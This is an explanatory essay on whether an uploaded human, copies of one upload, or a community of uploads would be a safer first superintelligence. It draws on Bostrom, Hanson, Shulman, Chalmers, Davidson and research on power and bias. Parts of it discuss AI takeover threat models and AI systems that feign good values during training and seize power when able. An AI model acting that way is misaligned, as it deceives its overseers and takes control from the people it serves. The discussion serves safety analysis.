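# Whether one uploaded human or a community of uploads would be safer as the first superintelligence

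## What uploads are, and the options being compared

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a mind into software. Researchers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how its parts connect and behave, and run a model of those parts on a computer. If the model is good enough, it behaves as that brain would. The resulting mind, called an upload, has the memories, skills and habits of the person who was scanned.

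Nobody has made an upload. Some people hope that the first superintelligence (a mind or organised group of minds that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field) could be one. An upload would start with human values, while a machine designed from scratch might not. Others answer that a human with that much power would be as dangerous as a machine. Anyone who wants the first superintelligence to come from human brains must also choose between one person, many copies of one person, and several different people.

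### Scan, interpret, run

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop the year before, is the usual starting point for the technical side. It divides the work into three steps. The first is scanning, in which technicians would preserve the brain, section it, and image all of it finely enough to show the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Most of the workshop's participants thought this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less. The second step is interpretation, in which software would turn the images into a model by tracing each cell from slice to slice, finding its synapses, identifying its type and estimating how it responds to signals. The results would go into a database, together with rules for how each kind of part changes from moment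 to moment. The third step is running the model, which would take a computer powerful enough for the brain, plus a simulated body and surroundings for it to sense and act in.

None of these steps requires anyone to know how a brain produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared uploading to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding what the program is for. Sandberg and Bostrom add, though, that researchers would need some understanding of brain function to know which data to collect and whether the copy was working.

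The plan also depends on an uncertain assumption, called scale separation, that below some level of detail, finer structure makes no difference to behaviour. If brains have no usable cut-off of this kind, whole brain emulation fails. A programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its chips. Most of the workshop's participants expected something similar in brains, with the cut-off somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry inside them.

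Copies could also vary in quality. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation of an individual, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills, from an emulation that shows the full range of human behaviour but isn't a copy of any particular person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, mentions a worse possible result, copies that can do some human tasks but are alien in other respects. Only the emulation of an individual is an upload in the strict sense, and the case for safety depends on this kind because a person's good character helps only if it survives the copying.

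A chatbot that imitates a person differs from an upload, even if it sounds the same. Suppose a company trains a language model on every letter, email and recorded conversation a woman has left behind. The model learns which words she tends to produce and may be very convincing, but its inner workings come from its own training and need not correspond to hers. Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation applies here. A simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results. They also state this formally. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and let its outputs be O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f,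 allowing for a relabelling of the states.

The difference shows up in situations nobody tested. A chatbot might match the woman on ten thousand questions for reasons unrelated to hers, then answer the next one differently than she would. An emulation should keep matching her because it runs the same process that produced her answers. But brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so even an excellent copy would soon differ from the original in detail, while staying within the range of things she might have done.

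In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) considers whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. He thinks it would probably be conscious, but is unsure whether it would be the same person. A comparison of safety can mostly leave both questions open, because it depends on what an upload would do. Chalmers also distinguishes destructive uploading, which slices up the brain and leaves only the upload, from nondestructive uploading, which would leave the original person alive. This distinction matters in practice because the original might have strong opinions about what the copy does. Chalmers saw no technology on the horizon for nondestructive uploading.

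### Three ways to become superintelligent

A new upload is no more intelligent than the person who was scanned. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of a later chapter of Bostrom's book, lists three forms superintelligence could take: a mind that does what humans do but much faster, a large group of smaller minds working together, and a mind that can do intellectual work no human can do at all. Each form corresponds to something engineers could do with an upload.

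The simplest way to make an upload more capable is to run it faster, which takes faster computers but no neuroscience. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagined a project four years ahead of its nearest rival, the lead she said the United States had on the atomic bomb. If the project's uploads ran at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand years to think in those four years.

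Copying an upload is about as easy. As Hanson pointed out, a copy needs no upbringing or training, so one good lawyer can become a thousand as fast as someone can pay for the hardware. Extra copies help most when a task splits into parts. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person, whereas one person at ten times the speed will find it in a tenth of the time. Numbers alone may not amount to superintelligence, since a thousand people at ordinary speed are a medium-sized firm. But a million copies at a thousand times human speed (both figures are invented) would do a billion person-years of work in a calendar year, far more than any firm has ever done.

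Modifying the upload so that it thinks better is the hard one. Hanson expected substantial changes to wait until people understood the brain's high-level organisation, and he regarded that point as the end of the upload era. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that nobody can safely change it. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way around this problem. Experimenters could alter many copies in ways that mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes, test them all, keep the best and delete the rest. Shulman expected most of the altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill.

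Speeding up or copying an upload takes no more understanding of the brain than making the upload did. Modifying it takes much more understanding, or else many failed experiments on minds very like people's. Speed and copying could also help with modification, since a fast upload with many copies could spend centuries of subjective time on neuroscience. It could also use that time to design an AI, which is why Salamon did not think a world of uploads would stay the same for long.

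### One person, many copies, or several people

A hypothetical person helps distinguish the options. Hanna is a 52-year-old water engineer who is honest, patient under pressure and good to work for. She also believes, and has never seriously questioned, that people who break a promise lose any claim on her help.

If Hanna is scanned and then runs as a single mind, she is a lone upload. Engineers may speed her up or modify her, but there is only ever one of her, and she makes every decision.

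If they run a thousand copies of her, the result is a copy group. Its members can do a thousand things at once, talk to each other, check each other's arithmetic and vote. But they all start with her values. If someone asks them on their first morning whether to help a town that has broken an agreement, nearly all of them will refuse, and that vote will reflect only one woman's opinion.

Hanson expected the copies to diverge as their experiences differed, and he guessed that a member of a million-copy family would try harder to be different. Shulman suggested that a group might prevent this if its members agreed to work for a short time and then be replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state. Either way, the copies all start as the same mind, and there is no guarantee that even one of a thousand Hannas would reconsider her view of promises, however different their working lives.

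A community of uploads starts from several people's brains. Suppose Hanna is one of eleven members, and the other ten come from different countries and trades and grew up with different religions or none. Some of them will object that her view of promises is harsh. Because they share power, they need a decision rule, which is the number of members who must agree before the group acts. If the number is one, any member can act alone. Six is a simple majority, and eleven gives every member a veto. A copy group could adopt such a rule too, but its members would be so alike that they would have far fewer disagreements to settle.

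Mixtures are possible. If each of the eleven ran a hundred copies, there would be 1,100 minds but only eleven sets of starting values. For many purposes the number of sets matters more, though writers on the subject sometimes overlook it. The glossary entry *Superorganism*, by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, applies Shulman's term for a group of related uploads whose members will accept deletion for the group's aims both to scans of many people and to many copies of one scan. Few authors have compared all three options. Bostrom's early warning about uploads concerns a single mind, and Shulman's paper is mostly about copies, so a comparison with a community of different people has to draw on separate arguments.

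### Why being first might matter

Much of the concern about who comes first depends on the idea of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or an upload that had enhanced itself and taken over would all count, so the agency need not be one mind. Hanna alone, the thousand Hannas and the eleven could each, in principle, become a singleton.

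*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes how an upload might become superintelligent. Someone enhances an upload until it is clever enough to find ways to enhance itself, and each improved version is better at making further improvements. If this happens suddenly, one upload reaches superhuman intelligence while everybody else is still at roughly the human level. It could then invent technologies that nobody else can match and, if it wished, stop anyone else from uploading. Rivals could not catch up, because the leader would improve faster than they did. The first upload's values would then determine much of what happens to everyone else.

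That story depends on one project pulling ahead quickly. If enhancement takes decades, or if several projects succeed within months of each other, nobody gets far enough ahead. Even a long lead is not always decisive. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union caught up.

Hanson doubted this for a different reason. In most societies, many groups could seize power if their members coordinated. Short people could kill all the tall people, but they don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because they can't know which group would be next. Uploads who lived, traded and borrowed among ordinary people would have the same reasons to keep the peace. This argument is persuasive for a large population of uploads with roughly human abilities, which is the case Hanson had in mind, but much less so for one superhuman mind, which would not need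 anybody's cooperation. Hanson also allowed that the first people uploaded could benefit from going first without seizing power. If scanning a new person costs far more than copying an existing upload, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job.

### How the question arose

In his 1994 essay, Hanson assumed that AI would be very hard to build, so people would learn to copy minds before they learned to design them. He was mainly concerned with economic questions: wages, population growth, and which kinds of people would agree to be copied many times. Bostrom's 2002 paper added the danger of a single upload being in control.

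Around 2010, discussion of the subject moved to the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected one powerful artificial mind to rule the world before long. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper, Hanson described the whole institute as dedicated to that proposition, which he and Yudkowsky had debated directly. Shulman's paper shifted attention from the lone upload to groups of copies. Salamon then asked in her talk whether the world would be safer if uploads arrived before other kinds of advanced AI. She thought it probably would, and was least sure whether anyone could make uploads arrive first.

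In his 2014 book, Bostrom described whole brain emulation as one of several routes to superintelligence and judged it attainable by very roughly the middle of the century. Researchers were already sharply divided. An earlier survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Whole brain emulation was included by 46% of respondents at conferences on general AI, but by none of the respondents from the hundred most-cited authors in AI.

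AI has since moved far ahead of brain emulation, contrary to Hanson's assumption. Researchers who still look to the brain for safety tend to want to copy only some features of a person. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) asks whether humans are safe, points to war and prejudice, and favors copying selected features, such as the capacity for cooperation. In 2025 and 2026 the wider debate has been about machines and how fast to build them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a grim forecast the year before, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. An upload could probably still come first only with a delay of that kind, and 2040 is about ten years before the date in Bostrom's book.

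## The argument that a copied human would have safe values

Engineers who design a mind from scratch have to give it values somehow, and nobody yet knows a reliable way to do that. Engineers who copied Hanna, the honest and patient water engineer, would get her values along with her memories and her knowledge of pumps. This is the main reason for thinking that an upload might be a safe first superintelligence. People who find it persuasive rarely spell out the steps, but it depends on four premises:

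1. A faithful copy of a person keeps that person's values.
2. The values of an ordinary person are decent enough.
3. They stay decent when the person gains vast power.
4. The result is better than what would probably happen otherwise.

The argument needs all three premises about the upload itself to be true. If someone gave each of them an 80% chance (an invented figure) and treated them as independent, the chance that all three were true would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. How bad those odds are depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a machine that will almost certainly kill everyone, Hanna is a much better choice even at those odds, and even a narrow-minded upload might count as decent enough. If developers have managed to build a kind machine, a very good Hanna may still be the worse choice.

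### Three possible advantages

In his 2014 book, Bostrom considered three reasons for thinking uploads would be safer than AI, and he had an answer to each. Only one of the reasons concerns values.

One reason is that people would understand an upload's abilities better than an AI's, because they have long experience of what human minds do well and badly. Bostrom found this plausible for an upload that has just been switched on, but knowing what an upload can do doesn't tell anyone how it will respond to changes meant to make it smarter. He thought AI might even be easier to understand, because careful programmers could design it to be understandable both as it is and as it changes. Today's leading AI systems aren't designed that way. They are produced by training on huge amounts of data, and their own developers struggle to explain them.

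Another reason is that uploads might bring a slower takeoff, meaning a slower rise from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Emulating a brain probably takes more computing power than running a well-designed AI, so uploads might have less spare hardware for a sudden expansion. An AI might also combine all the available computers into one giant mind, while uploads might gain only speed and numbers. A slower takeoff would give people more time to correct mistakes. Bostrom replied that it isn't clear why the takeoff would be slower, and that a slow one would make it more likely for several powers to emerge together, which he doubted was desirable. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, mentions that progress in emulation could come abruptly, which is a reason to expect a faster takeoff.

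Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, was more confident. He argued that the brain's messy structure would limit how fast anyone could improve an upload. He also pointed out that the world already had seven billion minds of human intelligence and none had taken it over. That is reassuring about one upload running at ordinary speed, but much less so about a million fast copies.

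The remaining reason is that uploads would inherit human motives. Bostrom granted that an upload would be more likely to have human-like goals than a machine that valued only paperclips. But he thought that capturing someone's values might require a very accurate copy, and that even a perfect copy might not be very safe, because humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel". He also warned that an attempt at uploading might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which would use mechanisms from the brain without copying anyone's character.

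### Copying a skill and copying a conscience

*Superintelligence 27* says that inheriting human values might take higher fidelity than making an agent that can do economically useful work. The difference comes partly from what people would test. Suppose a company scans Hanna and wants her copy to design pumping stations. If the copy gets the pressures wrong, a pump fails, somebody complains, and the engineers improve the emulation until the pumps work. Once the copy is doing profitable work, the company has little commercial reason to work for another ten years on the parts of Hanna that don't affect pumps.

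Her conscience might be among those parts. On most working days Hanna has no chance to do anything terrible, so a copy with a weaker sense of guilt could behave exactly as she would for months. If the copy's decisions match hers 999 times in 1,000 (another invented figure), the mismatches might be random slips, like those a tired person makes. But if they all fall on the rare occasions when she could gain a great deal by hurting someone without being found out, the copy has lost her conscience. Its average score would be the same in both cases.

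Nobody knows yet whether values are harder to copy than skills. They might be easier, if they depend on coarse features of the brain that survive a poor scan. Eth was fairly optimistic. He argued that small copying mistakes may be tolerable because brains are resilient to small disturbances, and that psychologists and psychiatrists could help screen uploads for antisocial tendencies, whereas no such profession exists for machines. Screening would probably catch a badly damaged mind. But psychiatrists judge character largely from a person's history, and a new copy has no history of its own, only memories of Hanna's. An intelligent copy would also know which answers Hanna would give, and could give them even if its values differed from hers.

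Accuracy is a bigger problem when engineers copy a person from behaviour instead of a scan. Cole Wyeth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2025 to train a neural network from scratch to imitate one person. Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of plan on the grounds that predicting what someone will do is harder than being that person. Training might therefore produce something smarter than Hanna that is good at acting like her, and nobody would know what it would do once it stopped acting. Wyeth accepted this reasoning but thought that recordings from the person's brain could make prediction easy enough for training to produce a real copy. A commenter on *Superintelligence 22*, from the same reading group, also said they would be much less comfortable switching on a model that only behaved like a person than one based on the brain.

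### Whose interests would an upload look after?

This argument assumes that the copying works and the upload has Hanna's values. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) was cautiously in favour of this outcome. He distinguished human-based AI, made by emulating or enhancing human brains, from AI made in other ways. He expected human-based systems to share the basic values of the people they came from, though their less basic values could shift with their circumstances. An upload who values her own survival may come to care more about uploads than about people with bodies. Hanna, for example, has spent her career making sure that people have clean water, but as an upload she would need electricity, spare parts, and water for cooling rather than drinking.

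Chalmers also expected an upload to inherit the imperfections of human values, including desires that people would rather not have. He took some comfort in how well we understand these imperfections. But he supported uploads mainly on grounds of human self-interest. He thought the moral choice between enhancing humans and creating an objectively better species could go either way.

How much starting values matter depends on an old dispute in philosophy. Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could want anything, while Kant thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, a superintelligent machine might become good whatever values it started with, and there would be much less reason to copy a person's. Chalmers leaned towards Hume without being certain. On Hume's view, Hanna would stay roughly as good or as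 bad as her starting values, however clever she became.

Wyeth distinguished two claims about how an upload relates to its original. *Weak upload sufficiency* is the claim that a typical upload cares "at least a little bit" about the person it came from. *Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible, so that the upload could act as an agent for whatever the original wanted before the scan. Wyeth was confident of the weak claim, provided the upload has a comfortable virtual environment and secure hardware and nobody drives it insane. He thought the strong claim was approximately true of some people and false of others, and suspected that near-perfect alignment would usually decay into the weaker kind as the two lives diverged.

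Both claims concern only the person who is uploaded. If Hanna's upload ruled the world, weak sufficiency would imply that it protected the original Hanna and tried to improve her life, but it would not assure anyone else of the same treatment. Many of us feel protective towards our younger selves, but that feeling doesn't extend to strangers. Under strong sufficiency, strangers would get whatever the original Hanna wanted them to have. That would be good for them if she were generous, but the claim could equally hold for a tyrant, whose perfectly loyal upload would be worse for everyone else than a disloyal one. Wyeth did not offer either claim as a guarantee for humanity. He doesn't believe there is a single set of "human values" to which anyone could align an AI. He wanted to upload more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent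 ones could restrain the others.

A lone upload would need some other reason to care about strangers. Most people do care about them a little, and that might be enough if the upload were powerful enough. Suppose Hanna cares about each stranger a millionth as much as she cares about herself (an invented figure). If her concern simply added up, eight billion strangers would matter to her as much as 8,000 Hannas, and she would spend nearly all her effort on them. Few people's concern adds up like that. Even if hers did, it would not help anyone she didn't care about at all. Suppose she thinks that people who break a promise lose any claim on her help. She would then do nothing for them, however many there were. Chalmers warned that if a very powerful AI is merely neutral about something we value, we can't expect the world to preserve it in the long run. The same applies to the people a very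 powerful Hanna doesn't care about.

Hanson has argued that it is more important for AI to obey the law than to share our values. On that view, Hanna could keep her opinion of promise-breakers as long as she obeyed the law. Chalmers answered that a system much more powerful than us, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey our laws, and its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

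The third premise is that Hanna's decency would survive ruling the world as an upload, a position no human has ever held. Bostrom doubted that anyone could predict whether even a person chosen for exceptional virtue would stay decent after gaining a superhuman mind and a real chance of world domination. Even without temptation, Hanna's values might drift as she lived through centuries of subjective time or let engineers modify her.

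### Would a machine be worse?

Eth's case for preferring an upload began with the difficulty of giving a machine human values. He thought it would be extremely hard to specify fairness or happiness in a form a machine could use, and an upload would not need the specification. This was a natural view in 2017, but developers now mostly skip the specification too. Language models learn a lot about human values from human writing, and developers then reward them for behaving well. The results are imperfect, but they make machines a stronger alternative to uploads than they were when people first proposed uploads as the safe option.

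In Forethought's rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson began from models of this kind and leaned towards thinking that a person taking over the world with AI's help would be worse than AI taking it over by itself. Evolution often rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. Developers try to reward AI for being helpful, harmless and honest, and they can watch it far more closely than a society can watch a person. Davidson therefore expected future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

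But minds that seize power are not a random sample. Davidson illustrated the problem with two bell curves, one for human values and one for AI values. The human curve is narrow because we know roughly what people are like. The AI curve has a better average but is much wider, because an AI could turn out to have very strange goals. If only minds with sufficiently bad values seize power, the AIs that do so could have worse values than the humans who do, despite the better AI average.

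An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose values are scored so that higher is better, and the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. Suppose also that any mind scoring below −1 seizes power if it can. The average score below a threshold t is μ − σφ(a)/Φ(a), where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, a = (t − μ)/σ, φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the area under that curve to the left of a. This gives an average of about −1.5 for humans who seize power and −2.8 for AIs that do, even though AIs as a whole have better values on average.

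Davidson then argued that this picture is too hard on AI. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how far they respect laws, property and other people's freedom, and less on what they want the future to contain. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but it would be weaker evidence that its other values were bad. Very bad outcomes under a human ruler may also be more likely than they seem. People who are willing to take over the world are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and some humans enjoy revenge and cruelty, which an AI with merely alien goals would not. He conceded that a ruler who already had everything would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat people.

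He also expected a human ruler to make more catastrophic blunders than a superintelligent AI. This applies less to an upload, who would also be superintelligent if the enhancement worked.

Davidson also had doubts about AI. He expected future models to get much more of their training from automated tasks such as software engineering, which reward whatever gets the job done. An AI trained that way might care a great deal about finishing things on schedule and little about anything people value. He thought such an AI would waste large parts of the future, though probably not all of it.

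Many readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed with Davidson. In the online discussion, a commenter whom others identify as evhub thought he was right only if AI is easy to align. If alignment is hard, evhub argued, an AI that takes over will probably have bad values as well as a desire for power. Evhub expected the growing use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, to make alignment harder. Another commenter argued that rewarding good behaviour can't distinguish a good AI from a clever bad one, because both will behave well while neither has a chance to take over. Someone objected that a mind that plays a kind character in every relevant situation is kind, but ruling the world is a relevant situation in which no mind has been tested.

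The experiments people cited don't settle much. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* collected several in which language models played games of trust and cooperation. In one, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Human players cooperated about 37% of the time. In another, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became reliably cooperative over successive generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying each other. These are old models and, as the commenter noted, they had no money to lose. Cooperation in a small game is also weak evidence of how a model or a person would use absolute power.

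Faked kindness is less of a problem with an upload than with an AI trained with rewards. An upload's values are copied from a person, so nobody has to infer them from its behavior during training. Hanna, the person copied, could also be hiding something, but she would have had to start decades before anyone thought of scanning her.

Davidson's critics also raised extinction. One argued that almost no competent person wants everybody dead, while many possible AI goals would kill everybody as a side effect. Most of what people want beyond food and shelter involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. Another replied that humans have always needed other people. Conquerors needed soldiers and subjects, but a ruler who could replace both with more agreeable AIs might do so. The first critic still thought almost any world with living people in it, except one of endless torture,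 was better than extinction because it could improve later. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, even a takeover by misaligned AI that left humanity alive would take away people's power and probably make the future much less good. An upload who kept people as an audience could do similar harm.

Davidson compared humans and AIs that seize power, but an upload need not seize it. A project could deliberately give power to someone trustworthy, which would avoid selecting for ruthlessness. A fair comparison would then also have to include AIs that would never have seized power. With the invented numbers, this raises the human average from −1.5 to 0 and the AI average from −2.8 to 1. Hanna would have to be more than one standard deviation better than the average person to beat the AI, and about one person in six is. The AI comes out ahead because the numbers follow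 Davidson's guess that its values will be better on average. Someone who thinks, as several of his critics did, that a superintelligent machine's goals will be close to random should prefer almost any upload.

One commenter in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* preferred Stalin to a machine because humans have to sleep, want other people to love them, have a single body that others can harm, and eventually die. Another pointed out that a dictator with powerful AI might escape most of these limits. An upload would lack several of them from the start, since it could keep backups of itself in many countries and would not die of old age.

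## Human failings that a copy would inherit

A perfect copy of Hanna would have her faults as well as her patience and honesty. She would make errors of reasoning, such as misjudging a risk or reading evidence to suit herself. She would be partial, caring more about herself, her family and her country than about other people. And she might start to behave worse once she had power, as many people seem to. Enhancement would affect these faults differently. A bigger and faster mind would correct some errors of reasoning, but it probably wouldn't make her less partial, and it would also give her the power that might make her behave worse.

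### Errors of reasoning

Many human errors come from limits on memory and time. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. The right answer was third, but 105 people chose first for most of the letters, apparently because words that begin with K come to mind more easily. When other researchers put the question to 3,088 people, only 52% made the mistake. An upload with a dictionary in memory could count the words instead of guessing.

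Intelligence also helps people avoid other errors, though less than one might expect. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, intelligence correlates at about .20 to .35 with performance on various tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that intelligence accounts for roughly 4% to 12% of the variation in scores. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) points out that such correlations are reliably positive, and that rationality might seem to be just a part of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. An enhanced Hanna would probably do better on tests like these.

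Myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's own side, seems to be an exception. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed experiments going back to the 1980s and found that the size of this bias had very little to do with intelligence. Early work by Perkins and colleagues found that more intelligent people thought of more arguments about a question, but the link was much weaker for arguments against their own position. Klaczynski and colleagues asked people to criticise flawed experiments. People with better verbal ability wrote better criticisms, but they were just as inclined as everyone else to be lenient towards experiments whose results they liked.

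In another experiment, Stanovich and West told one group that a particular German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. 78.4% said yes. They told another group that the Ford Explorer, an American car, had the same record, and asked whether Germany should ban it. Only 51.4% said yes. People above the median in intelligence showed as much bias as people below it. In related work with a very large group of university students, Stanovich and West found myside bias on 15 policy questions, and it was no smaller among the more able students on any of them.

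Students vary less in intelligence than the general population, which tends to shrink correlations but doesn't easily explain why several of these were zero. Nobody has tested minds far more intelligent than a clever student, so the results can't rule out an improvement at much higher levels.

Intelligence did help when the experimenters told people to set their beliefs aside. For instance, they asked people to assume that everything people smoke is good for them and that people smoke cigarettes, and then to judge whether it follows that cigarettes are good for them. It does follow, and more intelligent people find it easier to say so. Stanovich and colleagues concluded that intelligence helps people override a belief once they know they have to, but doesn't make them much better at noticing when they have to.

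This weakens the hope that Hanna would reason her way out of her prejudices. With a thousand years to think about people who break promises, she might produce many arguments, nearly all of them supporting what she already believed. She would do better if she knew she was biased about such people, but someone would have to tell her, and she would have to believe them.

However, she could test herself in a way that nobody can today. The car experiment needed two groups because anyone who read both versions would have guessed what it was testing. Engineers could start two copies of Hanna from the same saved state, give each a different version, and compare their answers over enough trials to average out the noise. Any remaining difference would measure her own bias. But someone would still have to think of the right test, which is unlikely if nobody suspects the bias.

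### Partiality

If someone shows Hanna an error in her arithmetic, she will want to correct it, but she may not want to correct her partiality. Most people think it right to care more about their own children than about strangers, and Hanna could think about this for centuries and become more convinced. Even the car experiment is hard to classify, because some of the people in it may have misjudged the evidence, while others may have cared more about lives in their own country.

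Experiments with money give a simpler measure of how far people favour themselves. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the others have no say. The researchers first asked 270 business students in Switzerland which of three options a responsible leader should choose. The leader could keep the default of 100 points for themselves and 70 for a follower, change this to 90 each, or take 150 and leave the follower 10. Only 3.3% said a responsible leader should take the 150. The researchers told everyone this result and then picked leaders at random.

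Some of these leaders had one follower and the same three options throughout. Of these leaders, 94 had rejected the selfish option in the poll, but 50 of the 94 took it at least once in the last ten of the fifteen rounds. Each time, the leader gained a dollar and an anonymous fellow student lost $1.20. These leaders had hardly any power, and they had heard what nearly everybody thought of the selfish option just before they chose it.

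### What power adds

Bendahan and colleagues gave 72 other leaders more power as the game went on. These leaders gained two more followers after five rounds, and after ten rounds they gained a new selfish option that added 150 points to their default pay, compared with 50 for the old one. Of the 67 who had rejected selfishness in the poll, only 13 (19%) never acted selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 47% of the leaders with a single follower. As these leaders gained power, their estimated chance of being selfish in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. For the other leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

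The researchers also ran a simpler experiment, in which 162 randomly chosen leaders made one decision each and there was no poll beforehand. They estimated these chances that a leader would take a selfish option:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Because the researchers assigned power at random, the difference can't be due to selfish people seeking power. But it may not show that power changed anyone's character either. The fourth option was much more tempting. The followers' total loss from the ordinary selfish choice also stayed the same however many followers there were, so in the longer game a lone follower lost 60 points, but each of three followers lost only 20. Some leaders may have taken the money because nobody would suffer much. This would still be worrying in an upload, since a ruler of billions can do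 enormous harm in amounts too small for any one victim to notice.

Honesty helped less than the researchers had expected. Leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty began the longer game less selfishly, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of gaining power. With only 168 leaders, they could have missed a modest effect. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) proposed that power corrupts such people through narcissism, particularly a sense of entitlement. The researchers measured testosterone but did not alter it, so the hormone may not have been the cause. If it was, engineers would have to decide how much testosterone to give an upload, because its hormone levels would be settings in a simulated body.

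*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar paid experiment, in which leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles in their reasoning. This suggests that power can affect how people think about a choice as well as what they choose.

A well-known older explanation, that power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view, has not held up well. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006), people who had been asked to think about having power were more likely to draw an E on their own foreheads so that it read correctly from their own side and backwards to anyone facing them. In another experiment, 42 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. They then read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant and sent a sarcastic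 email calling it marvellous to the friend who had recommended it. The friend didn't know the meal had been bad. Students who had written about having power were more likely to assume that the friend would spot the sarcasm. Their average rating of how sincere the message would seem was 3.74, against 4.84 for the others, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations.

When researchers at about twenty sites repeated the email experiment with 2,969 people, the averages were 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the test with the letter E in person and with online samples in the United States and Britain. Only the American sample leaned in the expected direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean that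 power made no difference. So remembering a moment of power probably has little effect on people's ability to see another point of view. Actually having power could have a different effect, and Bendahan and colleagues had criticised experiments like these for only asking people to imagine it.

In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) found that the effect of power depended on a person's moral identity, which is roughly how central being a moral person is to their idea of themselves. They tested this in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. When they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity acted more in their own interest, while people with a strong one acted less so. Feeling powerful also made the first group less aware of the moral side of a situation and the second group more aware of it. This is more encouraging about Hanna than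 the result on honesty. But the two teams measured different traits, and DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, while Bendahan and colleagues gave people control over money.

Larger reviews also report mixed results. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey and colleagues, 2025) combined 813 samples with 269,534 people and found good support for the theory that power makes people pay more attention to rewards, feel better and act with less restraint. That makes people bolder, which can be good or bad. Zhang and Wei (2023) reviewed 132 samples on unethical behaviour and found more of it among people with more power, but less among people with more status (the respect of others).

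Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found no significant overall effect of temporary feelings of power on helping others. But power increased helping by about 0.75 standard deviations when the behaviour was visible and seemed to reduce it by 0.37 when the behaviour was hidden, though the confidence interval for the reduction just included zero. The exact sizes are doubtful because this comparison used only 23 results, and some of the individual results listed in the paper have signs that don't match their confidence intervals. The pattern is still a bad sign for a lone upload, which could control what everyone else saw.

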